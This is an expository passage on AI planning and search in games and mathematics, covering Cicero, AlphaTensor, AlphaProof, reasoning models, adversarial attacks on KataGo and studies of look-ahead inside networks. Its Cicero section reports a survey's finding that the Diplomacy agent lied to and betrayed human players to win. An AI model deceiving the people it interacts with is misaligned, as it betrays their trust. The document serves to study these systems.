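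In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which played the full game of Diplomacy, including typed messages between players. A planning component used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, then chose Cicero's orders. Meta kept these predictions close to the way people actually play instead of using self-play alone. A language model trained on messages from human games took the planned moves as part of its input and wrote to the other players. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or gave too much away. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

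Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, partly by training it on a "truthful" subset of the human messages. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, argues that the attempt failed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. Once England believed that France was protecting the North Sea, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game it broke an agreement with Russia. According to the survey, some of Cicero's messages were outright lies, and repeated deception helped it win.

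Cicero may have broken some agreements because its planner recalculated as the game went on, so a promise that matched the plan when Cicero made it could conflict with the plan a few messages later. This defence does not fit the English case well, because Cicero plotted with Germany before it reassured England. Whether Cicero intended anything in the human sense is a separate question.

It is less clear how much the deception contributed to Cicero's victories. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They converted the messages into a formal representation of meaning so they could separate talk about moves from the rest of the conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but had difficulty with both deception and persuasion, and the team attributes its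 success to strategy. This is compatible with the examples in *AI Deception*, because a player can break promises without being especially good at getting people to believe them.

If Wongkamjan and colleagues are right, Cicero's results are weaker evidence for general planning than they appear. Cicero's planner chose from the legal orders on a fixed map, with exact rules and an agreed score, much as a poker program chooses from a list of bets. Cicero had the least advantage over people in conversation, the open-ended part of the game, where a player can propose anything and has to guess how others will respond.

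## Search and evaluation outside games, 2020 to 2026

AlphaZero's method needs legal moves, a way to work out what each move leads to, and an undisputed result. A board game comes with all three, but for other problems somebody has to build them. Some problems have a simulator, while others have only a checker, a program that tests whether a finished answer is correct. Preparing a town for a flood has neither, at least for the parts that depend on how people behave.

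### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they run neural networks. The textbook method for multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven, by adding some of the entries together first. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a program can cut large matrices into blocks and apply Strassen's method to the blocks, then again inside each block.

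Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the hunt for such shortcuts into a single-player game for a DeepMind program called AlphaTensor. The multiplication of complex numbers follows the same principle and is small enough to work through. Given four numbers a, b, c and d, the task is to compute ac − bd and ad + bc, which takes four multiplications if done directly. In the game, these two results start as a list of what the player still owes. On each move the player picks a combination of a and b and a combination of c and d, multiplies them, and adds the product to either result or both, or subtracts it. The player wins when nothing is owed:

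| Move | Product | Use | Owed to first result | Owed to second result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | ac − bd | ad + bc |
| 1 | (a + b)(c + d) | Add to second | ac − bd | −ac − bd |
| 2 | ac | Add to first, subtract from second | −bd | −bd |
| 3 | bd | Subtract from both | 0 | 0 |

Three moves correspond to three multiplications. A player wins by reaching zero, which proves that the resulting method is correct for all values of a, b, c and d. The player loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores highest. A player who reaches the move limit before reaching zero loses further points, based on an estimate of how many more moves the remainder would take.

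AlphaTensor uses AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and a tree search, but it usually has more than 10^12 legal moves, compared with a few hundred in Go. That is too many to list, so the network proposes a sample and the search considers only those. Fawzi and colleagues also made the search favour risk. A line of moves with a small chance of an excellent result is worth following because a good multiplication method has to be found only once, whereas a Go program has to withstand an opponent's best replies.

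Splitting a given table into a few products is very hard, so the team created practice puzzles by adding up random products, which gave tables it already knew how to split. AlphaTensor learned much better from a mixture of five million such puzzles and its own games than from either alone.

For 4 by 4 matrices, using Strassen's trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, the first improvement in 50 years, although it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the multiplications needed for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Combining its methods beat the best known results for more than 70 sizes. Training one network on all sizes up to 5 by 5 improved its results, a modest case of transfer between tasks. AlphaZero had needed a new network for every game, but these sizes are all variants of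 one problem.

*Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) applies a more conventional search technique to the same problem and points out that AlphaTensor needed a complex network and several phases of training. It reports that training took a week on 64 TPUs, but this figure excludes the 1,600 processes that played the games on other TPUs. People had also done the conceptual work in advance. Mathematicians already knew that a fast multiplication method is equivalent to a short list of products that add up to a fixed table, and DeepMind's team chose which coefficients a move could use.

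The same framing later worked without AlphaZero's search. In May 2025 DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which general-purpose language models propose changes to computer programs and an automatic test scores the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications.

AlphaZero's method has also worked on other problems that can be simulated. Programs based on it have optimised the control of quantum systems and found faster sorting routines, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Chemistry is harder to simulate because nobody has exact rules for reactions. In 2018 Marwin Segler and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks to plan how to make a molecule. Each move replaces the target with simpler molecules that could react to form it, and the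 search succeeds when suppliers sell every remaining molecule. A network trained on published reactions predicted which steps were likely to work, but only laboratory tests can confirm the plan.

### Proof as a game

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Hubert and colleagues describe, treats proving a theorem as a game in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The position consists of this goal and the facts proved so far. A move is a tactic, a short command such as "treat even and odd n separately". Lean either rejects the command or carries it out and returns the new position, which here has two goals, one for even n and one for odd n. The program wins when no goals are left and Lean accepts the whole proof. It loses a point for each tactic, which rewards short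 proofs.

The search chooses tactics with almost the same formula as AlphaGo Zero, but the value Q now measures how close a proof is to completion:

Q = γ^(n − 1)

Here n is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a line three steps from the end would score 0.81 and one ten steps from the end would score 0.39. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part needs a proof, so the search first tries the part that looks hardest. This resembles minimax, in which a move is valued by its result against the strongest reply.

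A chess program can practise repeatedly from one starting position, but AlphaProof needed many different theorems to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them and can learn from either. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, and AlphaProof's training on its own attempts then took 80,000. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof also started with human knowledge. DeepMind had already trained its network on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics and on 300,000 steps from human proofs.

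For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying again. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates:

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
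|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 percentage points in each competition (first two rows). With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

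At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer, Gemini generated candidates, and AlphaProof refuted the wrong ones and proved the right ones. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

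Tree search remained in use in this field for a while. Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, combines it with informal reasoning and reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

### What the checker supplies

Lean serves AlphaProof as the rules serve a chess engine. It rejects invalid steps, works out what remains to be proved after a valid one, and determines when the proof is complete. A program can therefore make millions of bad attempts without counting any of them as a success. This matters more as proofs get longer, because one wrong step can invalidate everything that follows, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, explains.

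Aletheia, a DeepMind research agent built on Gemini, writes proofs in ordinary language and has no formal checker. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that human experts gave it 95.1% on a difficult set of Olympiad-style problems. It was much less dependable on research questions. According to a summary of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the team ran it on 700 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 212 candidate solutions. Human experts had to examine these to find the valuable ones, and the team then counted 13 problems as addressed.

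Most real plans are harder to evaluate, because experts can't tell whether they are correct just by reading them. A computer can check that an evacuation plan has enough bus seats and doesn't send two convoys down the same narrow road, but it can't tell from the plan whether residents will leave when an official tells them to.

A checker also tests only what somebody has written down. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four checks for a major proof in Lean, one of which is whether the formal statement matches the informal one (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Experts can agree on that fairly quickly for a famous conjecture, but the flood officials would first have to agree on what counts as a successful evacuation.

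### Adding tree search to language models

AlphaZero's search might still help language models if they could supply their own simulator and evaluation. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested this on chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting order), Connect Four and Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board). They trained a network with the same design as Google's Gemini models, but only on text records of games. The network can list the legal moves in a position, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and write out the position that follows a given move. In chess, it wrote the next position correctly more than 99% of the time, even from random boards that would never arise in play.

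In external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the network whenever it needs a position or an evaluation. These are the ratings within the experiment's own pool of players:

| Game | Without search | With search | Simulations per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1367 | 1707 | 2,000 | 340 |
| Chess960 | 1278 | 1602 | 2,000 | 324 |
| Connect Four | 98 | 499 | 1,000 | 401 |
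| Hex | 713 | 1048 | 500 | 335 |

On a public rating scale for chess engines, search raised the chess rating from 2923 to 3209, a gain of 286 points. The gains in Connect Four and Hex are somewhat inflated because the versions without search used the network's estimates in a cruder way, which lowered the rating by about 50 points in chess. In Hex, an ordinary game program supplied the rules.

These gains are far smaller than the 2,130 points that search added to AlphaGo Zero. One likely reason is that the network had learned chess from Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish produces these by searching, so the network already had much of the benefit of search before it looked ahead.

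In internal search, the network does the searching itself, without a separate program. Schultz and colleagues turned small minimax trees into text and trained the network to write them out before choosing a move. In one position, it initially ranked a weaker move first, but found the only winning move after writing out its three top-ranked lines one step further. Its playing strength rose as it wrote larger trees.

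Both versions depended on positions that a strong engine had already scored. Schultz and colleagues call the design of good evaluations for general conversation an open question.

The January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a failed attempt to copy AlphaGo and AlphaZero by splitting answers into steps and searching over them with Monte Carlo tree search. The paper gives two reasons for the failure. First, text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and when the team limited the number of continuations at each point, the model got stuck on mediocre answers. Second, the search relied on a value network to judge unfinished reasoning, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that was accurate enough. Unfinished reasoning is difficult to judge because a promising start and a hopeless one may look equally sensible. AlphaGo's value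 network had improved along with its play, but DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle.

### Thinking longer without a tree

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. The model wrote out its reasoning in one continuous text, and training rewarded it when a program could confirm the final answer, such as a number in a mathematics problem or code that passed its tests. Training did not score the individual steps. In the version trained this way from the start, accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reasoning also grew longer, and the model began to reconsider earlier steps.

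A model trained like this can do some of what a tree search does. It can try an approach, find a contradiction, then go back and try another in the same text. Schultz and colleagues prescribed the format of the tree, whereas a reasoning model learns whatever habits tend to lead to correct answers. Hubert and colleagues note that for R1 and OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, both in training and while answering. Each doubling of compute therefore brings a similar improvement, much as it does in the middle range of a chess engine's search.

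Noam Brown built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, worked on the Diplomacy program Cicero, and joined OpenAI in 2023 with the stated aim of making the methods from these games general. At the time, Brown estimated that the search AlphaGo Zero did before each move improved its play as much as about 100,000 times as much training would have. In an October 2024 talk, after helping to develop the reasoning model o1, Brown said that 20 seconds of computation per hand had improved a poker program as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger.

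Brown mainly carried over a lesson about where to use compute. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, but its public descriptions include neither counterfactual regret minimisation nor an explicit search tree. Under the strict definition of method transfer, which requires the same algorithm to work on a new task, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof qualify but reasoning models do not. Like AlphaZero, though, reasoning models learn from their own attempts when there is a reliable way to tell success from failure. For problems with a checker but no simulator, this way of learning has transferred, but tree search mostly has not.

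### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems far harder than any at an Olympiad, and most of the solutions came from general language models working as agents. Aarhus University distinguishes formal systems, which write proofs in Lean, from informal ones, which write in ordinary language, and says the strongest of both kinds typically run on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. Even AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May, uses AI agents to write the Lean proofs.

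| Result | What found it | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Three Olympiad problems, July 2024 | AlphaProof, with tree search | Checked every step of the search |
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Claude agents, over 11 days | Checked a proof that mathematicians already knew in outline |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, in 88 hours | Checked the finished proof, which took 17 more hours |
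| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude, with months of expert guidance | The only form in which the proof appeared |
| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, December 2026 | DeepMind agents running on Gemini | Checked the main theorems |

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's agents showed that this can happen. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove. One group unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, so the staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents exchanged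 2.7 million messages before reaching the proof.

This procedure resembles a tree search in that it abandons weak lines and puts more effort into promising ones. People and language models, not a formula over visit counts, judged which unfinished ideas deserved more work, and OpenAI describes no AlphaZero-style search. DeepSeek could not get this kind of judgement from a value network in 2025. The New York Times article *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* puts the likely cost in the millions of dollars and quotes Brown calling the procedure a "very expensive process" whose costs should fall.

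The human contribution varies widely. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres relays Quanta Magazine's contrast between those months of guidance and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the Cohen–Lenstra proof, which concerns statistical patterns in number theory, came from a system of agents called Cogentic, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

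Smaller models can do this kind of work too. In August, Google (2026) announced that teams of agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is cheaper than its largest models, had solved seven open problems. One was a conjecture by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The proof was more than 40 pages long, and Lean verified it.

The agents can also use Lean differently from AlphaProof, whose tree search works one tactic at a time. That approach suits a competition problem better than a proof with thousands of parts. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic gave Claude a one-line statement of the goal. Agents working in parallel then wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics. Choosing the intermediate statements is much of the planning in a long proof.

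One direct comparison supports the same conclusion. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested a system of coordinated agents on two research papers about Erdős problems, and the system formalised all seven target theorems in Lean. Aristotle, which uses tree search, failed on both papers after tens of hours. LeanMarathon's developers ran the comparison themselves, and formalising a known proof is a different task from discovering one, so the result is only weak evidence about which approach finds better ideas.

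Some of this work is more open-ended than any board game, because the system can decide to report a result other than the one it was asked for, which a chess engine cannot do. In August, Claude was trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis when it found a different new result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic calls the result an unintended byproduct of the original request. Claude wrote it up and recommended that a human number theorist examine it.

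### Plans with neither a simulator nor a checker

Mathematicians can eventually settle whether a proof is right, but no comparable success of AlphaZero's method has appeared for flood plans or company strategies. The obvious substitute for a checker is another language model that scores each plan, but the search would then look for the plan with the highest score. If the scores are sometimes wrong, a longer search has more chances to find a bad plan with a high score. Silver and colleagues described the same weakness in minimax, which carries evaluation errors to the top of the tree.

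Trying plans out would correct errors in how the program evaluates them, but only slowly. A chemist can test a proposed synthesis within days or weeks and feed the result back into the program. Floods are too rare for that, and even after a flood, officials will not learn what would have happened if they had sent the buses an hour earlier. A language model can draft their evacuation plan and may well improve it by reasoning for longer. But its information about how residents behave comes from written accounts of earlier floods, and it has no equivalent of AlphaZero's practice games.

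## Weaknesses and look-ahead inside superhuman players, 2022 to 2026

A program that learns only by playing itself sees only the positions that arise in those games, and its rating is weak evidence of how well it plays in any others. From 2022, researchers led one of the world's best Go programs into unfamiliar positions, where it lost to an opponent that human beginners could beat. These games tested whether the trained system's skill transfers in the easiest case, from ordinary positions to odd ones in the same game. Other researchers looked inside game-playing networks to find out whether they plan or only recognise patterns.

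### An attacker that plays Go badly

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It learns much as AlphaZero does, and is rated above the best human players once it runs about 128 simulations per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

The team trained the attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo and had it learn only from its own moves, because ordinary self-play would have produced another strong Go player. The attacker also used tree search, with KataGo's network choosing KataGo's moves within the search. This required running the network on any position, but not seeing its weights. The attacker first played early training versions of KataGo with search turned off, because it would have learned little from losing every game. As its win rate rose, the team switched to later versions and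 then let KataGo search more and more before each move.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting a quirk of the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and under the computer rules those stones cancelled KataGo's points there. KataGo passed as if it were far ahead, and lost. When the team barred KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

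Training a new attacker against the corrected KataGo took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and exposed a more interesting weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring. In one game, the attacker began the inner group on move 20 and started surrounding the ring on move 74, and KataGo could still have saved its stones until move 189. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

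More search helps KataGo, but slowly:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

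Part of the reason is that the attacker learned to set up the capture further ahead than the search could see. In the games Wang and colleagues examined, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million simulations. A search that stops before the capture relies on the network's evaluation, and the network evaluates rings badly.

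The attacker plays poorly against other opponents. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A beginner on the research team also beat it. It may have played slightly below its ability because its search modelled people's replies on KataGo's.

A person can learn to use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a team member ranked one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot on the server, which ran a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues think a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent virtually every time. The same approach beat Leela Zero, a separately trained Go program, so the weakness isn't peculiar to one network.

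### Average and worst case

Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4500 with 512 simulations per move, when the top human player was rated 3845. Under the Elo formula, that 655-point lead gives KataGo an expected score of 0.977 per game, or 97.7 points over 100 games against players of that standard. If an attacker that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo replaced one of the 100 opponents, the expected total would fall to 96.8, which nobody would notice, but it would fall to 2.7 if the attacker played all 100 games.

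The first total describes average-case strength, and the last is an upper limit on worst-case strength, since a better attacker might lower it further. Ratings measure average strength against the opponents a player happens to face. They also assume that players can be ranked in a single order, but here amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The attacker's rating, if based only on its games with KataGo, would be about 620 points above KataGo's.

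Poker researchers had faced the same problem with Alberta's 2009 program, but they could calculate the program's exploitability. Go is too large for that calculation, so an attack can reveal a weakness, but nobody can show that none remain.

### Three attempts at a defence

The ring looks like an easy weakness to repair because it has a clear description and anyone can tell a novice how to avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs.

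KataGo's developers had already tried one of these defences. From December 2022 they started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions. For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

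The third defence addressed a suspected cause, KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Such a network might judge whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, and this could go wrong when the stones form a loop. The team therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a design that can compare distant points directly.

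| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, to December 2023 | Two "gift" stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on rings, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on rings, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring with a tiny inner group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
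| Nine rounds | Ring with many loose stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't take a stone back because of the rule against repeating a position. All the other attacks use rings of stones that look much alike to a person. KataGo learned to handle the rings that appeared in its training without learning what they had in common.

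The defences helped somewhat. The attacker with many loose stones won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 simulations, and its progress then stalled. But the nine rounds of training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version won 66% of games against the defended one, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The transformer result is weaker evidence of vulnerability than the others, because that program had received little training and the attacker used more than four times as much computing as it did. Even so, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without adaptation, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the opponent always shares the program's misjudgements.

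*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolution with transformer blocks. Tseng and colleagues note that the combined network resists rings better than a similar convolutional network but still misjudges some. It is also better at recognizing ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaZero-style programs learn late. To test ladder recognition, the researchers froze each trained network and added a small output that predicted whether a ladder would succeed, using only the network's internal numbers.

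### Do people have the same blind spots?

Go players have always set traps for one another, and professionals fall into them, so one could argue that the attacks show only that KataGo, like every player, has weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test for this. An observer who knows how the game will end picks a few moments for a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know the ending, to take over from the program. If the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program has failed where people would not. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who takes over at the right moment will almost always capture the small group and save the ring. The researchers infer this from how obvious the capture is and did not run a trial to measure it, but the attacker's novice ranking supports the inference.

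The comparison isn't quite fair to KataGo, though, because the attacker trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics chip against an opponent that never changed. Nobody has been able to play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a human professional, and an attacker who could might well find a weakness. People differ more clearly from KataGo in how they respond once a weakness is known. A novice who hears about the ring can defend against its variants, whereas KataGo needed a great deal of new training and then lost to the next variant.

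KataGo is still stronger than every human player in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game against it but won the match 2–1, starting each game with two extra stones. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the deciding game, lists five hours of thinking time for Shin and 20 seconds a move for KataGo. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early and protected a lead worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win with sound Go, whereas a strong amateur who knew about rings could beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine stones.

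The same newspaper notes that people are at a psychological disadvantage because, when the program ignores a group that seems to be in danger, they assume it has already found an answer. They are usually right, but the ring attack works because the program sometimes hasn't found one. Anyone relying on a superhuman planner outside games would face the same difficulty, since its rare blunders can look like brilliant moves beforehand.

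### Changing the rules

Unlike an odd position, a changed rule tests whether a player's skill carries over to a different game. People can at least start playing a modified game once someone explains the change. A programmer can similarly edit a conventional engine's simulator, but the engine's evaluation still reflects the old game. A chess engine would still value an extra queen highly in antichess, where it is a burden because a player wins by losing every piece.

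*EngineLab*, a benchmark that Gu and Yuan presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much such values change. Its players are simple strategies, each with a different combination of weights on 11 features of the game. Gu and Yuan ran round-robin tournaments under seven sets of modified chess rules and scored each feature by its Banzhaf index, the average benefit of adding it to combinations of the others. Six of the 11 features helped under some rules and hurt under others. The most valuable feature differed in five of the seven variants.

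They also had a program start learning each variant with what it had learned in another, for all 42 ordered pairs of variants. This helped when the variants were similar and reliably hurt when the objective was reversed. The experiment tests weighted strategies, which are closer to Shannon's 1950 formula than to Stockfish or AlphaZero, so it can't show how badly a top engine would perform. It does show that even small changes to a game can turn good evaluations into bad ones.

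The leading programs adapt by retraining, so the training method transfers. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes retraining AlphaZero for nine altered versions of chess, such as one without castling. Volunteers have instead started from KataGo's existing network and trained it further for unusual tasks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* collection includes a network for a game in which Black starts with 17 to 20 stones and tries to hold the entire board. Some of what KataGo had learned was evidently worth keeping, but the game still needed its own training and modified code.

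Poker strategies can also be fragile. *Characterizing robustness of strategies to novelty in zero sum open worlds* kept ten poker programs fixed while changing the rules or scoring in five ways, and some of the changes severely disrupted the results.

Language models can read a new rule, which removes one obstacle. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on atomic chess, where a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. Across 200 positions, the models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. The researchers had selected positions where the two sets of rules conflict, so the gap would probably be smaller in an average position. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then. In the most common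 kind of failure, the models correctly applied the new rule while reasoning about a move, found that it refuted the move, and then played the move anyway.

### What would count as planning inside a network

A program that combines a network with search plans because it is built to. It is less clear how a network picks a strong move in a single pass, without search, as Leela's network and a chess transformer trained to play without search both can. The network may have learned to work out later moves internally, or it may have stored a vast number of associations between board patterns and good moves. As with AlphaGo Zero's network, game results alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

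To plan, a network must at least represent a future move or position, and that representation must affect its current move. Planning in Shannon's fuller sense also requires comparing alternatives. If the network only matches patterns, changing its internal numbers for a square that matters two turns later should have no special effect on the current move, and extra time to compute should not improve its play. Reading a future move from these numbers does not prove that the network plans, because it might hold that information without using it.

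In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network looks ahead with the tree search switched off. They chose tactical puzzles with one best line that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. For example, White gives check with a knight, Black must capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers ran the network on a slightly different position, copied its internal numbers for one square into the original run, and measured how far the odds of the correct first move fell. Copying the numbers for a square where a later move would land, such as h4, had an unusually large effect. Switching off particular connections between squares gave further causal evidence of look-ahead. A simple decoder could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network's numbers with 92% accuracy, in positions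 where Leela finds a single best line.

These results contradict a pure pattern-matching account, but only for the kind of position tested. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, did not test whether the network compares different sequences of moves, and could not describe the algorithm it uses. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, partly addressed these limits by finding that the network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one sequence, although this varied greatly from position to position.

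A network that looks ahead may still not choose the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, for which the network finds the solution in its middle layers but finally favors another move. It attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead, much as the language models overrode their own analysis in atomic chess. Look-ahead and pattern matching thus operate in the same network.

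### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. The worker can't pull boxes back, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and reward. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of the rules. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries internal numbers forward from one step to the next.

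The researchers could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from those numbers, and altering the numbers changed what it did. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a puzzle. The network also sometimes walked the worker in circles before starting, which gave it more steps to compute. The team showed that training had rewarded this delay, which would not help a network that only recalled stored patterns. With some modification, the network also solved puzzles much larger than those it had trained on.

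*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. The network keeps several grids of numbers that match the warehouse floor, each tied to one direction. A high number on a square means a box arriving there will be pushed in that direction. At each step, the network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, while negative numbers at obstacles make routes through them less likely. The weights that extend a path encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a simulator as well as a way to plan with it.

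This strengthens the case that the method transfers, because it shows that ordinary training can produce planning that nobody designed. It does not strengthen the case that the trained system transfers. The system's plans consist of pushes across a grid in fixed directions, so it can handle a bigger warehouse but could not represent a different kind of action, such as making a phone call.

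## Language models: do game scores and planning scores rise together?

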